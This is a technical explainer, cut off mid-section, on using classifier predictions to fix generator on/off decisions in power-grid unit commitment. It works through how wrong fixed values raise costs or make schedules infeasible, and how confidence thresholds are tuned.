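# Using machine-learning predictions to fix on/off decisions in power grid scheduling: what happens when the prediction is wrong

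## What is unit commitment, and how can a prediction make it smaller?

Unit commitment is the problem of choosing which generators in a power system are on in each hour, and at what output, so that supply meets demand at the lowest cost. Grids cannot cheaply store enough electricity to meet demand, so production has to follow consumption hour by hour. Each time a generator starts, it costs money, and while running it cannot go below a minimum output. A coal or gas unit may also need hours to start, so grid operators have to decide in advance which units will be running tomorrow evening.

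In much of the United States, an independent system operator runs both a region's grid and its wholesale electricity market. It solves unit commitment the day before delivery to settle the market, and solves variants of it later to check that supply will be sufficient. Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson (2018), in *On Mixed Integer Programming Formulations for the Unit Commitment Problem*, describe the usual day-ahead version: hourly decisions over 36 to 48 hours for hundreds to thousands of generators, on a network with up to tens of thousands of lines. Operators have up to three hours for the whole process, but they spend much of it checking bids and testing the result, so they would like the optimisation to finish in 10 to 15 minutes.

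Variable wind and solar output makes operators recompute schedules more often, as Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026) point out in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*. Planning for long-duration storage and multi-day weather also extends the scheduling horizon beyond the customary 24 hours, according to Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026) in *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*.

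A grid operator solves almost the same problem every day, since the plants and lines hardly change even though demand, weather and bids do. A classifier trained on past solutions can therefore predict much of the next one, which leaves the solver less to do. The consequences of a wrong prediction depend on which part of the problem it affects.

### The problem in symbols

The commitment variable $u_{g,t}$ is 1 if generator $g$ is on in hour $t$ and 0 if it is off. Two further yes/no variables mark changes: $v_{g,t}$ is 1 in an hour when the unit starts, $w_{g,t}$ in an hour when it stops. The remaining variables can take any value in a range. They are the output $p_{g,t}$, the reserve $r_{g,t}$ that the unit holds back, and $s_{b,t}$, the demand left unserved at bus $b$ (a bus is a node of the network, where lines, generators and customers connect). The version below mostly follows Knueven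 and colleagues, with reserve and line limits in the form that Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, used. The objective is to minimise total cost:

$$\min \sum_t \Big[ \sum_g \big( c_g\, p_{g,t} + n_g\, u_{g,t} + k_g\, v_{g,t} \big) + \lambda \sum_b s_{b,t} \Big]$$

$c_g$ is the cost of each megawatt-hour, $n_g$ is the hourly cost of keeping the unit running regardless of output, and $k_g$ is the cost of starting it. Real models use cost curves made of several straight segments, but this doesn't change anything essential. The last term penalizes load shedding.

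**Demand balance.** Output plus unserved demand must equal demand, where $d_{b,t}$ is the forecast demand at a bus less the wind and solar power available there:

$$\sum_g p_{g,t} + \sum_b s_{b,t} = \sum_b d_{b,t}$$

A soft constraint, unlike a hard one, may be broken at a penalty. The variable $s$ makes this balance soft on one side, because any shortage is allowed at a price of $\lambda$. On the benchmark that Pramita and O'Sullivan use, $\lambda$ is $12,533 per megawatt-hour. They also add a variable for surplus power, priced at $500 per megawatt-hour. Without it, the equation would have no solution when the minimum outputs of the units that are on add up to more than demand.

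**Output limits.** A unit that is on produces between its minimum and its maximum, and its reserve has to fit under the maximum too. A unit that is off produces nothing:

$$P^{\min}_g u_{g,t} \le p_{g,t}, \qquad p_{g,t} + r_{g,t} \le P^{\max}_g u_{g,t}$$

**Ramping.** Output can change only so fast from one hour to the next:

$$p_{g,t} - p_{g,t-1} \le RU_g\, u_{g,t-1} + SU_g\, v_{g,t}, \qquad p_{g,t-1} - p_{g,t} \le RD_g\, u_{g,t} + SD_g\, w_{g,t}$$

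The first inequality caps the rise in a unit's output at $RU_g$ if the unit was already on, and at the start-up limit $SU_g$ if it has just started. The second inequality limits decreases in the same way, so a unit must come down to the shut-down limit $SD_g$ before the hour in which it stops. A decision to switch off at midnight therefore limits output at 11 p.m.

**Minimum up and down time.** An equation first ties the three yes/no variables together, and two sums then keep a unit on for at least $UT_g$ hours after a start and off for at least $DT_g$ hours after a stop:

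$$u_{g,t} - u_{g,t-1} = v_{g,t} - w_{g,t}, \qquad \sum_{i=t-UT_g+1}^{t} v_{g,i} \le u_{g,t}, \qquad \sum_{i=t-DT_g+1}^{t} w_{g,i} \le 1 - u_{g,t}$$

If the minimum up time is four hours, the first sum for hour 10 covers starts in hours 7 to 10. A start in hour 8 makes the left side 1, so $u_{g,10}$ must also be 1. The constraints also account for the unit's history before the schedule begins. If the unit started two hours before the first hour of the schedule, it has to stay on for the first two hours. These constraints are hard in all the formulations discussed here, meaning that a schedule can't violate them in exchange for a penalty.

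**Reserve.** The units together must keep a margin $R_t$ in hand against forecast errors and failures:

$$\sum_g r_{g,t} \ge R_t$$

Knueven and colleagues make this constraint soft as well, with a penalty on any shortfall.

**Line limits.** The flow on each line $l$ must stay within its capacity $F_l$ in both directions:

$$-F_l \le \sum_b \delta_{l,b} \Big( \sum_{g \text{ at } b} p_{g,t} + s_{b,t} - d_{b,t} \Big) \le F_l$$

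The bracket is the net power entering the network at bus $b$, and $\delta_{l,b}$ is the share of it that flows on line $l$, calculated from a linear approximation of alternating-current physics. N-1 security requires the grid to stay within limits after the loss of any single component, so the model repeats this constraint for every possible line failure, with different shares each time. The number of constraints therefore grows with the square of the number of lines. Xavier and colleagues note that it can easily exceed hundreds of millions for a system with more than 10,000 lines, although satisfying a very small subset normally guarantees the rest.

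### Why the yes/no variables make it hard

Every expression above is linear, so if all the variables could take any value in a range, the problem would be a linear program (LP). Solvers handle LPs quickly, even very large ones. Because some variables must be whole numbers, the problem is instead a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Pramita and O'Sullivan describe unit commitment as strongly NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance.

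Unit commitment is difficult partly because a generator's possible outputs have a gap. Suppose one has a minimum output of 100 MW and a maximum of 300 MW. It can be off or produce anything from 100 to 300 MW. LP methods rely on the average of two allowed solutions also being allowed, but the average of "off" and "on at 100 MW" is 50 MW, which this generator cannot produce. Each on/off decision, one per unit per hour, also doubles the number of combinations. Ramping limits and minimum up and down times link the hours, so they cannot be scheduled separately.

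Once every $u_{g,t}$ has a value, the start and stop variables follow from the commitments. Only outputs, reserves and penalties are left, all continuous and all in linear constraints, so the remaining problem, dispatch, is an LP. Predicting commitments is attractive because a complete set of correct predictions would remove the hard part of the problem.

Solvers deal with a MILP by branch and bound. They first let every yes/no variable take fractional values between 0 and 1 and solve the resulting LP. Because this LP allows more than the real problem does, its cost is a lower bound: no real schedule can be cheaper. If some variable comes out at, say, 0.4, the solver creates two subproblems, one with that variable at 0 and one with it at 1, and solves an LP for each. It goes on splitting, and abandons a branch when the LP there has no solution, or when its bound is no better than the cheapest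 whole-number schedule found so far. Commercial solvers also add extra inequalities that cut away fractional solutions and raise the bound. The search can stop before it has covered everything, because at any moment the solver holds a best schedule with cost $C$ and a proven bound $LB$. The optimality gap is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{C - LB}{C}$$

so a schedule that costs $1,000,000 against a bound of $997,500 has a gap of 0.25% and is at most that far from the best.

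How much splitting the solver has to do depends heavily on how the constraints are written. Knueven and colleagues explain that the sums for minimum up and down time became standard because, with only the start/stop equation added, they describe a unit's allowed on/off patterns exactly, so the LP already has a whole-number optimum. Adding ramping and other constraints generally destroys this property, but the bounds stay good, and many unit commitment problems need little or no splitting to reach a reasonable gap. American operators began moving to MILP in 2005, and Knueven and colleagues cite an estimate that the change saves $5 billion a year. A learned method therefore has to compete with a mature technique that also proves the quality of its solutions.

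A simplified model of the Irish power system shows the scale of the problem. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research organisation, used it for a competition in 2025, and much of the recent work uses it too. *Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026), whose method won the competition, describes the model as having 51 thermal units, which make electricity from heat, and a horizon of 72 hours. Each instance has 19,296 binary variables, 14,328 continuous variables and 44,327 constraints. Only 51 × 72 = 3,672 of the binary variables are commitment variables, but ignoring the constraints, the number of on/off patterns they allow has more than 1,100 digits. The model treats the country as a single bus and so has no line limits, which means experiments on it can show a good deal about wrongly fixed generators but nothing about wrongly dropped lines.

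### What goes into the classifier and what comes out

Training requires many solved instances, each pairing the data available before the solve with the schedule the solver returned. Operators have years of such records. Researchers mostly generate their own by randomly varying a demand profile and solving the resulting instances.

The models' inputs differ between studies. Ramesh (2021), in *Machine Learning Assisted Model Reduction for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment*, uses only the demand at each bus. Za'ter and colleagues use three hourly series, for total demand, solar and wind. Fritz and colleagues add the number of hours each unit has already been on or off, because a unit must stay on or off for a minimum time before it can switch. They also include derived quantities such as the highest net demand in the last three hours and the time of day. Xavier and colleagues include production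 costs, because market bids change daily.

The output is a number between 0 and 1 for each unit and hour, which one reads as the probability that the unit is on in the best schedule:

$$\pi_{g,t} \approx \Pr\big(u^*_{g,t} = 1 \mid \text{inputs}\big)$$

One of the simplest ways to get the prediction is to look up similar past instances. Fritz and colleagues take the 50 most similar and average the unit's status in them, counting on as 1 and off as 0 and weighting each instance by one over its distance from the new one. With just two past instances, one at distance 1 with the unit on and one at distance 3 with it off, the average is $1/(1+\tfrac{1}{3}) = 0.75$. Other studies use logistic regression or neural networks, which also output a number between 0 and 1. For transmission, the classifier estimates whether each line is critical, meaning at or near its limit.

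Each of these numbers covers one unit in one hour, and nothing ensures that together they form a feasible schedule. Za'ter and colleagues show a predicted schedule that matched the solver's in 98.7% of its entries but was still infeasible because it broke minimum up and down times. In a schedule of 3,672 entries, 98.7% agreement leaves about 48 differences. The reference schedules are also approximate. Those for the Irish system have an optimality gap of up to 0.25%, and several different schedules can fall within that gap, so a prediction that differs from the reference is not necessarily bad. In about a fifth of test instances, the pipeline of Za'ter and colleagues found a cheaper schedule than the solver had found alone.

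### Fix, suggest or drop

An operator can use such predictions in three different ways, and Xavier and colleagues tried all three on the same large test systems.

Fixing a commitment variable means setting it to its predicted value before the solver starts, which makes it a constant and shrinks the problem. Usually, only variables whose predictions look safe are fixed, and the rest are left free. Ramesh tested a rule that fixes a unit only if the classifier predicts it will be on all day or off all day. Xavier and colleagues also used a milder form, which requires a unit to have the same status in two consecutive hours but leaves the solver to determine whether it is on or off.

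A warm start uses the same prediction, but only as a suggestion. The solver tries to complete or repair it into a full schedule. If that works, the solver starts with a good schedule and can discard expensive branches sooner. A poor suggestion wastes time but does not rule out any schedule.

Dropping a line limit removes a constraint instead of a variable. Operators have long used their experience to choose which limits to give the solver, because it could not handle them all. The classifier replaces or supplements that choice.

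Xavier and colleagues measured speed-ups against a baseline that began with no line limits and added them as violations appeared. Predicting the necessary limits gave a 2.8-fold speed-up, which rose to 4.3-fold with warm starts and 10.2-fold when they also fixed variables. The warm start therefore contributed a factor of about 1.5 and fixing a further 2.4. Ramesh also judged that warm starts preserve solution quality but in most cases save little time. People accept the risks of fixing because it gives this larger speed-up. Many combine the two, as Za'ter and colleagues do when they fix the most confident predictions and use the rest as a warm start.

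But fewer variables do not guarantee a faster solve. In *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one 24-hour instance of a 73-bus system. With nothing fixed, the solver went through about 328,000 subproblems in 1,149 seconds. When they fixed about 10% of the commitments on the advice of a large language model, the solver needed about 63,000 subproblems and 178 seconds. When they fixed the same share at random, it needed 1.19 million subproblems and 3,005 seconds, and the schedule cost about 6% more. Solve times on a single instance are noisy, so the exact size of the slowdown means little, but the result suggests that fixing commitments does not always help.

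### Restriction and relaxation

Let $X$ be the set of all schedules that satisfy every constraint of the original problem. Fixing keeps only those members of $X$ that agree with the fixed values. It is a restriction: the new set $X_F$ lies inside $X$. Wang and colleagues prove the two consequences. Any schedule that the solver finds in $X_F$ satisfies all the original constraints, and its cost cannot be lower than the best cost in $X$:

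$$X_F \subseteq X \quad \Rightarrow \quad \min_{X_F} \text{cost} \;\ge\; \min_{X} \text{cost}$$

The first of these results holds only if $X_F$ is nonempty, and a restriction can remove every feasible solution. A single fixed value that conflicts with a minimum down time makes the reduced problem infeasible, even though the original was solvable.

Dropping a limit does the reverse. It is a relaxation: the new set $X_R$ contains all of $X$ and possibly more.

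$$X \subseteq X_R \quad \Rightarrow \quad \min_{X_R} \text{cost} \;\le\; \min_{X} \text{cost}$$

A relaxation keeps every valid schedule but can also admit invalid ones, and the solver will return an invalid schedule if it is cheaper than every valid one. The solver will still report success, because the schedule satisfies every constraint it was given. To find the overload, someone has to compute the flows on the lines whose limits were dropped. If no line is overloaded, the schedule is also the best one for the full problem, since a schedule that is cheapest in the larger set and belongs to $X$ must be cheapest in $X$. Xavier and colleagues use this fact in a procedure that checks all the limits after each solve, restores any that were violated and solves again, so a wrong prediction about a line can add solving time but doesn't make the final schedule incorrect.

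Fixing decisions can also hide how far a schedule is from the optimum, because the solver measures its gap against a lower bound for the reduced problem. Suppose the best schedule overall costs $1,000,000 and the fixed values rule out everything below $1,050,000. The solver will find the $1,050,000 schedule and report a gap of zero, while the true gap is nearly 5%. Fritz and colleagues avoid this in their tests by comparing every schedule with the bound from the full problem. An operator short of time does not have that bound, because the decisions were fixed to avoid solving the full problem.

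Many proposed methods fix variables and drop limits in the same run. The reduced problem is then neither a restriction nor a relaxation of the original, so its cost can be above or below the true optimum. A low cost may come from good predictions or from a schedule that overloads a transmission line.

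## What happens when one fixed on/off decision is wrong?

Fixing one on/off decision at the wrong value can raise the cost slightly or leave the solver with no feasible schedule. The outcome depends on demand, the other units, and how much the solver can still adjust to compensate. A system of three generators over four hours is small enough to work through by hand.

### Three generators, four hours

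| Unit | Minimum output | Maximum output | Cost per MWh | Before hour 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 MW | 100 MW | $20 | on |
| B | 30 MW | 60 MW | $30 | off |
| C | 10 MW | 40 MW | $60 | off |

B has been off long enough to start at any time, but once it starts, it has to stay on for at least three hours. A and C can switch on or off in any hour. There are no start-up costs, ramping limits, reserve requirements or transmission lines. Demand is 70 MW in hour 1, then 130, 150 and 110 MW in hours 2 to 4.

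A is the cheapest unit and can cover hour 1 alone. From hour 2 on, demand exceeds A's 100 MW capacity, so a second unit has to run, and B is cheaper than C. In hour 4, A has to drop to 80 MW because B must produce at least 30 MW.

| Hour | Demand | A | B | C | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 MW | 70 MW | off | off | $1,400 |
| 2 | 130 MW | 100 MW | 30 MW | off | $2,900 |
| 3 | 150 MW | 100 MW | 50 MW | off | $3,500 |
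| 4 | 110 MW | 80 MW | 30 MW | off | $2,500 |

This is the best schedule, and it costs $10,300. It has twelve commitment variables, four for each unit. A perfect classifier would predict that A is on throughout, B is off for the first hour and on for the next three, and C is off throughout.

### Four mistakes

Suppose the classifier predicts that B is off in hour 2, and the operator fixes that one value and leaves the rest to the solver. C runs in B's place, with A producing 100 MW and C producing 30 MW, so the hour costs $3,800 instead of $2,900. B then starts in hour 3, and its minimum up time runs past the end of the schedule, which the constraints allow. The total is $11,200, about 9% more than necessary. Every customer has power, and the solver reports the schedule as optimal because it is the cheapest one with B off in hour 2.

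Wrongly fixing B off in hour 3, the peak, is much worse. A and C can produce only 140 MW together and demand is 150 MW, so 10 MW goes unserved. If the model requires all demand to be served, the reduced problem is infeasible. The mistake also keeps B from running in hour 2, because B would have to stay on through hour 3 if it started in hour 1, or through hour 4 if it started in hour 2. C has to replace it in hour 2 at an extra $900.

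If demand in hour 3 had been 140 MW instead of 150 MW, the problem would have stayed feasible with the same wrong value, but the cost would have risen by $2,100. A wrong value in one hour can also cause a shortage in another. If demand is 150 MW in hour 2 and 140 MW in hour 3, and B is still fixed off in hour 3, A and C have just enough capacity to cover hour 3. But the minimum up time keeps B off in hour 2 as well, which leaves that hour 10 MW short even though none of its on/off decisions were fixed.

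Too much generation can be as bad as too little. If the operator fixes both A and B on in hour 1, they produce at least 50 + 30 = 80 MW, but customers use only 70 MW. The value for A is correct and only the value for B is wrong. If the operator had fixed only B on, the solver could have switched A off for hour 1, run B at 60 MW and C at 10 MW, and switched A back on in hour 2, for a total cost of $11,300. Fixing A on rules out this schedule, even though that value is correct. A large real unit could rarely stop for a single hour, but A can in this system.

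Finally, suppose the operator fixes B on in hour 2, off in hour 3 and on in hour 4. B starts in hour 2, so the minimum up time requires it to be on in hour 3. Written out for hour 3, the constraint is

$$v_{B,1} + v_{B,2} + v_{B,3} \le u_{B,3}, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad 0 + 1 + 0 \le 0$$

Output doesn't appear in this inequality, so neither dispatch nor load shedding can remove the violation. The wrong value is again B off in hour 3, but this time the operator has also fixed the correct values for the hours before and after, so the solver cannot move B's start.

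The mildest mistake, fixing B off in hour 2, costs $900 on its own, but it gets worse in the same way when correct predictions are fixed along with it. C is off all day in the best schedule. If the operator also fixes those four correct values, only A is left to meet the 130 MW of demand in hour 2, and the problem becomes infeasible because 30 MW goes unserved.

### Kinds of failure

Surplus tends to get less attention than shortage. Za'ter and colleagues train their network to penalize wrongly turning a unit off 1.5 times as much as wrongly turning one on, because they expect a missing generator to cause infeasibility and an extra one only to add cost. In the example, wrongly turning on C in hour 2 would only add $400, because C would run at 10 MW in place of A, but wrongly turning on B in hour 1 would make the schedule infeasible.

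Surplus is mainly a danger when demand is low or the wind is strong. The training data of Za'ter and colleagues include hours in which wind and solar power cover all demand. In those hours, any running unit produces too much unless batteries or pumped storage can absorb the excess. Yang, Li and Jian (2025), in *Solving Unit Commitment Problems with Graph Neural Network based Initial Commitment Prediction*, recognise that when too many units are running, their combined minimum output can exceed demand. They found this rarely happened in their experiments, but their demand balance includes no wind or solar power.

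A single fixed decision can break a unit's operating rules even when nothing else is fixed. If a unit still has two hours of its minimum down time left when the schedule begins, fixing it "on" in either hour makes the problem infeasible. A classifier that receives only demand, wind and solar forecasts cannot account for the earlier shutdown.

Ramping limits usually cause trouble indirectly, when a schedule that obeys them can't meet demand. Suppose A can raise its output by only 10 MW an hour. The correct commitments still work, since B can make up the difference. With B off in hour 2, A can rise from 70 to 80 MW and C can add 40 MW, which leaves 10 MW of demand unmet even though the two units have 140 MW of capacity.

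The exception is at the start of the schedule. If A was producing 100 MW just before hour 1 and its shut-down limit is 60 MW, it can't be off in hour 1, because the solver can't change what A was producing before the schedule began.

Reserve can run short even while every customer has power. If the original example required 20 MW of reserve, A and B would provide only 10 MW in hour 3, because their capacity is 160 MW and demand is 150 MW. C would need to be on, so "C off", which was correct without a reserve requirement, would be an error. The requirement can also depend on the schedule itself. Ramesh and Li (2022), in *Feasibility Layer Aided Machine Learning Approach for Day-Ahead Operations*, require enough reserve to cover the failure of the largest generator. Wrongly fixing a unit off then removes the reserve it would have provided and can also raise the requirement, because the other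 units may have to produce more, which increases the largest possible loss.

In a network, the location of the missing unit matters too. Suppose B, C and all the demand are in one town, and A supplies it over a line that carries at most 80 MW. With B off in hour 2, the town gets 80 MW from A and 40 MW from C. It is 10 MW short even though A has 20 MW to spare, because the line is full.

Simple arithmetic can catch some of these failures before the solver starts. Wang and colleagues check whether the generators left free can meet demand in each hour, and they also check ramping. In the example, comparing demand with the capacity still available exposes the shortage in hour 3. But these checks test only necessary conditions. In the variant with demand of 150 MW in hour 2 and 140 MW in hour 3, B isn't fixed in hour 2, so a check of each hour separately counts its 60 MW as available and misses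 the problem, which is that B can't run in that hour because of its minimum up time.

### What "feasible" means when constraints are soft

Whether these failures count as infeasible depends partly on which constraints the modeller made soft.

UnitCommitment.jl, a software package for unit commitment, charges $1,000 by default for each megawatt of shortage or surplus in each time step, and $5,000 for each megawatt above a line's limit, according to its *Data Format* documentation. Reserve requirements must be met unless the user sets a penalty. The format has no penalty for breaking a ramping limit or a minimum up or down time. The model in the third challenge of the Grid Optimization Competition, a contest funded by the US Department of Energy, divides the constraints similarly. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) describes penalties for power imbalance, overloaded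 lines and reserve shortages. The model enforces minimum up and down times by excluding any start too soon after a shutdown and any shutdown too soon after a start.

This division makes some sense. Shortages vary in size, so one can put a price on each missing megawatt. But a unit that needs four hours before it can restart cannot restart in two, however high the penalty is set.

The price of a shortage is usually called the value of lost load. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, recommended raising its figure from $3,500 to $10,000 per megawatt-hour (MISO, 2024). The federal energy regulator approved the increase in April 2025 (Cook, 2025, *FERC Approves Increase in MISO Value of Lost Load to $10K*). The table uses the new figure for shortage and the Irish benchmark's $500 per megawatt-hour for surplus.

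| Fixed values | Problem | Cost if demand balance is hard | Cost if it is soft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $10,300 | $10,300 |
| B off in hour 2 | C replaces B | $11,200 | $11,200 |
| B off in hour 3 | 10 MW short | infeasible | $112,100 |
| A and B on in hour 1 | 10 MW surplus | infeasible | $15,800 |
| B on, off, on in hours 2 to 4 | Minimum up time broken | infeasible | infeasible |

With B off in hour 3, generation costs $12,100 and the 10 MWh of unserved demand adds $100,000. The solver reports that this schedule is feasible and optimal, which is correct for the problem it received. Someone reading only the solver's status would not learn that some demand is unserved.

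In a model that penalises only unserved load, such as the one described in LTB's *DCUC*, a schedule with B off in hour 3 counts as feasible, but a schedule with both A and B on in hour 1 does not.

The cost of a failure also depends heavily on the chosen penalty price. The schedule with B off in hour 3 costs $22,100 at UnitCommitment.jl's default penalty, $47,100 at MISO's old value and $137,430 at the Irish benchmark's penalty of $12,533. In all three cases, the generators run identically and the same customers lose power. Average cost increases are therefore hard to compare between studies that used different penalties.

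The solver violates whichever constraint is cheaper to violate. In the town behind the 80 MW line, it can shed 10 MW of demand or overload the line by 10 MW. At UnitCommitment.jl's default prices, shedding is cheaper, so customers lose power. If shedding cost $10,000 and overloading still cost $5,000, the solver would overload the line.

Results from the Irish system fit this pattern. Fritz and colleagues tested a method that takes the complete schedules of the 50 most similar past instances, solves the dispatch for each and keeps the cheapest feasible one. Complete past schedules already respect each unit's rules, and the method found a feasible solution for all 525 test instances. Yet its optimality gap averaged 5.4% and reached 90% in the worst case, a cost about ten times the lower bound. The three-unit example has a gap of 91% with B off in hour 3. Fritz and colleagues model load shedding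 as a very expensive source of supply, so the worst case probably left demand unserved, although they report only the cost.

Their own method, which fixes only some of the values, failed outright on between one and seven of the 525 instances, depending on its settings. Every failure was a violation of a minimum up or down time. This is expected when the demand balance is a soft constraint, because shortages then add to the cost and the unit rules are the main remaining cause of infeasibility. A claim that a method is "100% feasible" should therefore come with the amount of unserved demand, since the solver may have returned a schedule that leaves demand unmet.

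### Wrong predictions that do no harm

So far, "wrong" has meant "different from the best schedule". In practice, researchers compare a prediction with its training label, which is the schedule the solver returned, and many differences from that schedule don't matter.

Suppose the example also includes a unit B2, identical to B except that it costs $30.10 per megawatt-hour. The best schedule stays the same. If the classifier confuses the two units and predicts B2 on and B off in hours 2 to 4, six of the sixteen values are wrong, so the accuracy is 62.5%. But the schedule is still feasible because B2 can do everything B did, and the 110 MWh it produces cost only $11 more. The on-off-on pattern for B has only one wrong value in sixteen, an accuracy of 94%, yet it has no feasible dispatch.

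Near-identical units are common in test systems, and a real power station may also have several units of the same design. Yang and colleagues built systems of up to 1,080 units by duplicating the data for eight. If ten units are identical and five must run in a given hour, there are 252 equally good ways to choose them, but a training label records only one. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues had the solver collect up to ten high-quality schedules for each case and used them all as training examples.

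Swapping two similar units is harmless only if the predictions for both units are consistent. Suppose B and B2 cost the same, and the solver's past schedules used each on half of the days. A probability of 0.5 for each is then a reasonable prediction. Either unit could be on or off in an optimal schedule, but rounding both probabilities up runs an unnecessary unit, and rounding both down leaves hour 3 short by 10 MW.

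The same thing happens when whole schedules cost nearly the same. Starting a unit an hour earlier may cost almost exactly as much as it saves in fuel elsewhere. Za'ter and colleagues predicted a schedule with 98.7% accuracy, but it was infeasible. After they corrected it, it was cheaper than the solver's schedule, so at least some of the remaining "errors" were improvements.

### Why accuracy says little about feasibility

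Average accuracy gives every on/off decision the same weight. Each error from swapping two identical generators counts as much as an error that leaves a needed generator off at peak demand. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether the decisions are feasible together or how many are wrong, since a larger system has more errors at the same accuracy.

In *Spatio-Temporal Deep Learning-Assisted Reduced Security-Constrained Unit Commitment*, Ramesh and Li (2023) trained a standard neural network on each of four test systems and tried it on 270 days per system. They fixed a value when the predicted probability was at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and gave the solver the rest as a warm start. The number of wrong values per day in the table is calculated from the accuracy and the number of units.

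| Test system | Generators | Accuracy | Wrong values per day | Infeasible days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 buses | 17 | 97.01% | about 12 | 0 |
| 73 buses | 45 | 95.65% | about 47 | 7 |
| 118 buses | 54 | 97.62% | about 31 | 4 |
| 500 buses | 90 | 99.04% | about 21 | 13 |

The system with the highest accuracy had the most infeasible days. The number of errors per day doesn't predict which systems fail most often either. The 73-bus system had more than twice as many wrong values per day as the 500-bus system but about half as many infeasible days. This is partly because accuracy covers all predictions, rounded at 0.5, while the operator in this experiment fixed only the confident ones. A wrong value with a predicted probability of 0.6 lowers the accuracy but cannot make the problem infeasible, because the solver is free to change it.

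Within one system, a more accurate classifier probably fails less often. Ramesh and Li also trained a network that takes account of the grid's layout and the order of the hours. It was more accurate than the standard network on all four systems and produced no infeasible days. But no level of accuracy separates safe from unsafe across systems. The standard network produced 13 infeasible days on the 500-bus system, even though its accuracy there was two percentage points higher than the other network's 97.04% on the 73-bus system.

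Counting whole schedules is more informative than counting individual values. When Fritz and colleagues fixed every commitment variable on the Irish system, only 58 of 525 schedules were feasible. That count also depends on which rules the test includes. *Machine Learning Assisted Approach for Security-Constrained Unit Commitment* (2021) leaves out minimum up and down times, and acknowledges that adding them might make more predictions infeasible. If a test like that allowed load shedding, the on-off-on schedule for B would count as feasible, with 10 MW unserved in hour 3.

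## How do confidence thresholds decide which predictions to fix?

Fixing every prediction usually fails, so most methods fix only the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold and leave the other on/off decisions to the solver. Raising the threshold lowers the risk of fixing wrong values but leaves more decisions to the solver. If the threshold is too high, solving takes nearly as much work as before.

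### One cut-off or two

The crudest rule fixes a unit on if its predicted probability of being on reaches a single cut-off, and off otherwise, so the solver only has to find the dispatch. Ramesh tried this on 289 test cases for a 24-bus system. With a cut-off between 0.5 and 0.7, 48 of the reduced problems (16.6%) were infeasible. The number rose to 85 at a cut-off of 0.8 and to 261 (90.3%) at 0.9.

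A cut-off of 0.9 is cautious only about switching units on. A unit with a probability of 0.85 is very likely needed, yet this rule turns it off, and the remaining units can't meet demand. A lower cut-off makes fewer problems infeasible but runs more unneeded units. Ramesh also tried fixing only the "on" predictions and leaving the rest to the solver. None of those problems were infeasible, and the method still saved about half the solving time on average. However, the scheduling model had no minimum up and down times, which a wrong fixed value could violate.

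With two thresholds, an operator can be cautious in both directions. For unit $g$ in hour $t$, with predicted probability $\pi_{g,t}$, lower threshold $\underline{\tau}_g$ and upper threshold $\overline{\tau}_g$, the rule is:

$$u_{g,t} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi_{g,t} > \overline{\tau}_g \\ 0 & \text{if } \pi_{g,t} < \underline{\tau}_g \\ \text{free} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the three-generator system has two days with the same net demand as before but different amounts of load and wind, so the classifier gives B a different probability on each day. A and C stay free on both days.

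| Probability that B is on | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Tuesday | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Best schedule on both days | off | on | on | on |

With a single cut-off of 0.5, B is off in hour 3 on Monday, which leaves the system 10 MW short. On Tuesday, B is on in hour 1, when A alone would be enough. Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 fix four of the eight values, all correctly, and the solver finds the best schedule on both days.

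Ramesh and Li used the same thresholds for both of their networks, but only the standard network made any test cases infeasible. The network that accounts for the grid's layout also saved more time, an average of 38.6% compared with 32.0% for the standard network, even though the standard network's average leaves out its infeasible cases. With the more accurate, layout-aware network, the cost rose by about 0.04%, less than the 0.1% gap the solver was allowed.

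A confidence threshold of 0.9 doesn't correspond to a fixed level of reliability. Predictions that meet it may be much more reliable for one network than for another, and the same can be true of two generators within one network.

### Setting thresholds for each unit

According to Fritz and colleagues, most researchers choose one pair of thresholds for all generators. They compared this practice with two alternatives. Both use validation cases, which are solved cases that the classifier has not seen in training, to give each generator its own thresholds.

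One alternative looks for the worst misprediction. For each unit, it takes the lowest probability the classifier gave in any hour when the unit was in fact on, and the highest it gave in any hour when the unit was off:

$$\underline{\tau}_g = \min \{\pi_{g,t} : u^*_{g,t} = 1\}, \qquad \overline{\tau}_g = \max \{\pi_{g,t} : u^*_{g,t} = 0\}$$

Here $u^*$ is the solver's schedule, and the minimum and maximum are taken over all hours of all validation cases. If Monday and Tuesday are the validation cases, B's thresholds are 0.30 and 0.60. Below 0.30 B was always off, and above 0.60 it was always on. For some units the classifier completely separates the on hours from the off hours, so the lower threshold is above the upper one. Fritz and colleagues then set both thresholds to the midpoint, and the rule fixes almost every decision for that unit.

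This method has two weaknesses. A single unusual day can permanently widen a unit's interval, and the method treats all mispredictions as equally serious. For example, it would leave a variable unfixed to avoid confusing two identical generators, even though that mistake wouldn't raise the schedule's cost.

Fritz and colleagues propose the other alternative, which takes cost into account. The user chooses a tolerance, say 5%. With the thresholds applied, every validation case must then have at least one schedule that agrees with all the fixed values, satisfies the constraints and costs at most 5% more than the reference schedule. Among the thresholds that meet this condition, the method looks for those that leave the fewest decisions free.

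### How the tuning works

For a single validation case, one can write the fixing rule as two linear constraints and add a limit on cost, where $C^*$ is the reference cost and $\varepsilon$ the tolerance:

$$1 - u_{g,t} \ge \underline{\tau}_g - \pi_{g,t}, \qquad u_{g,t} \ge \pi_{g,t} - \overline{\tau}_g, \qquad \text{cost} \le (1+\varepsilon)\, C^*$$

If $\pi_{g,t}$ is below the lower threshold, the right side of the first inequality is positive, so $u_{g,t}$ must be 0. Otherwise, the inequality has no effect. Similarly, the second inequality forces $u_{g,t}$ to be 1 if $\pi_{g,t}$ is above the upper threshold, and has no effect otherwise.

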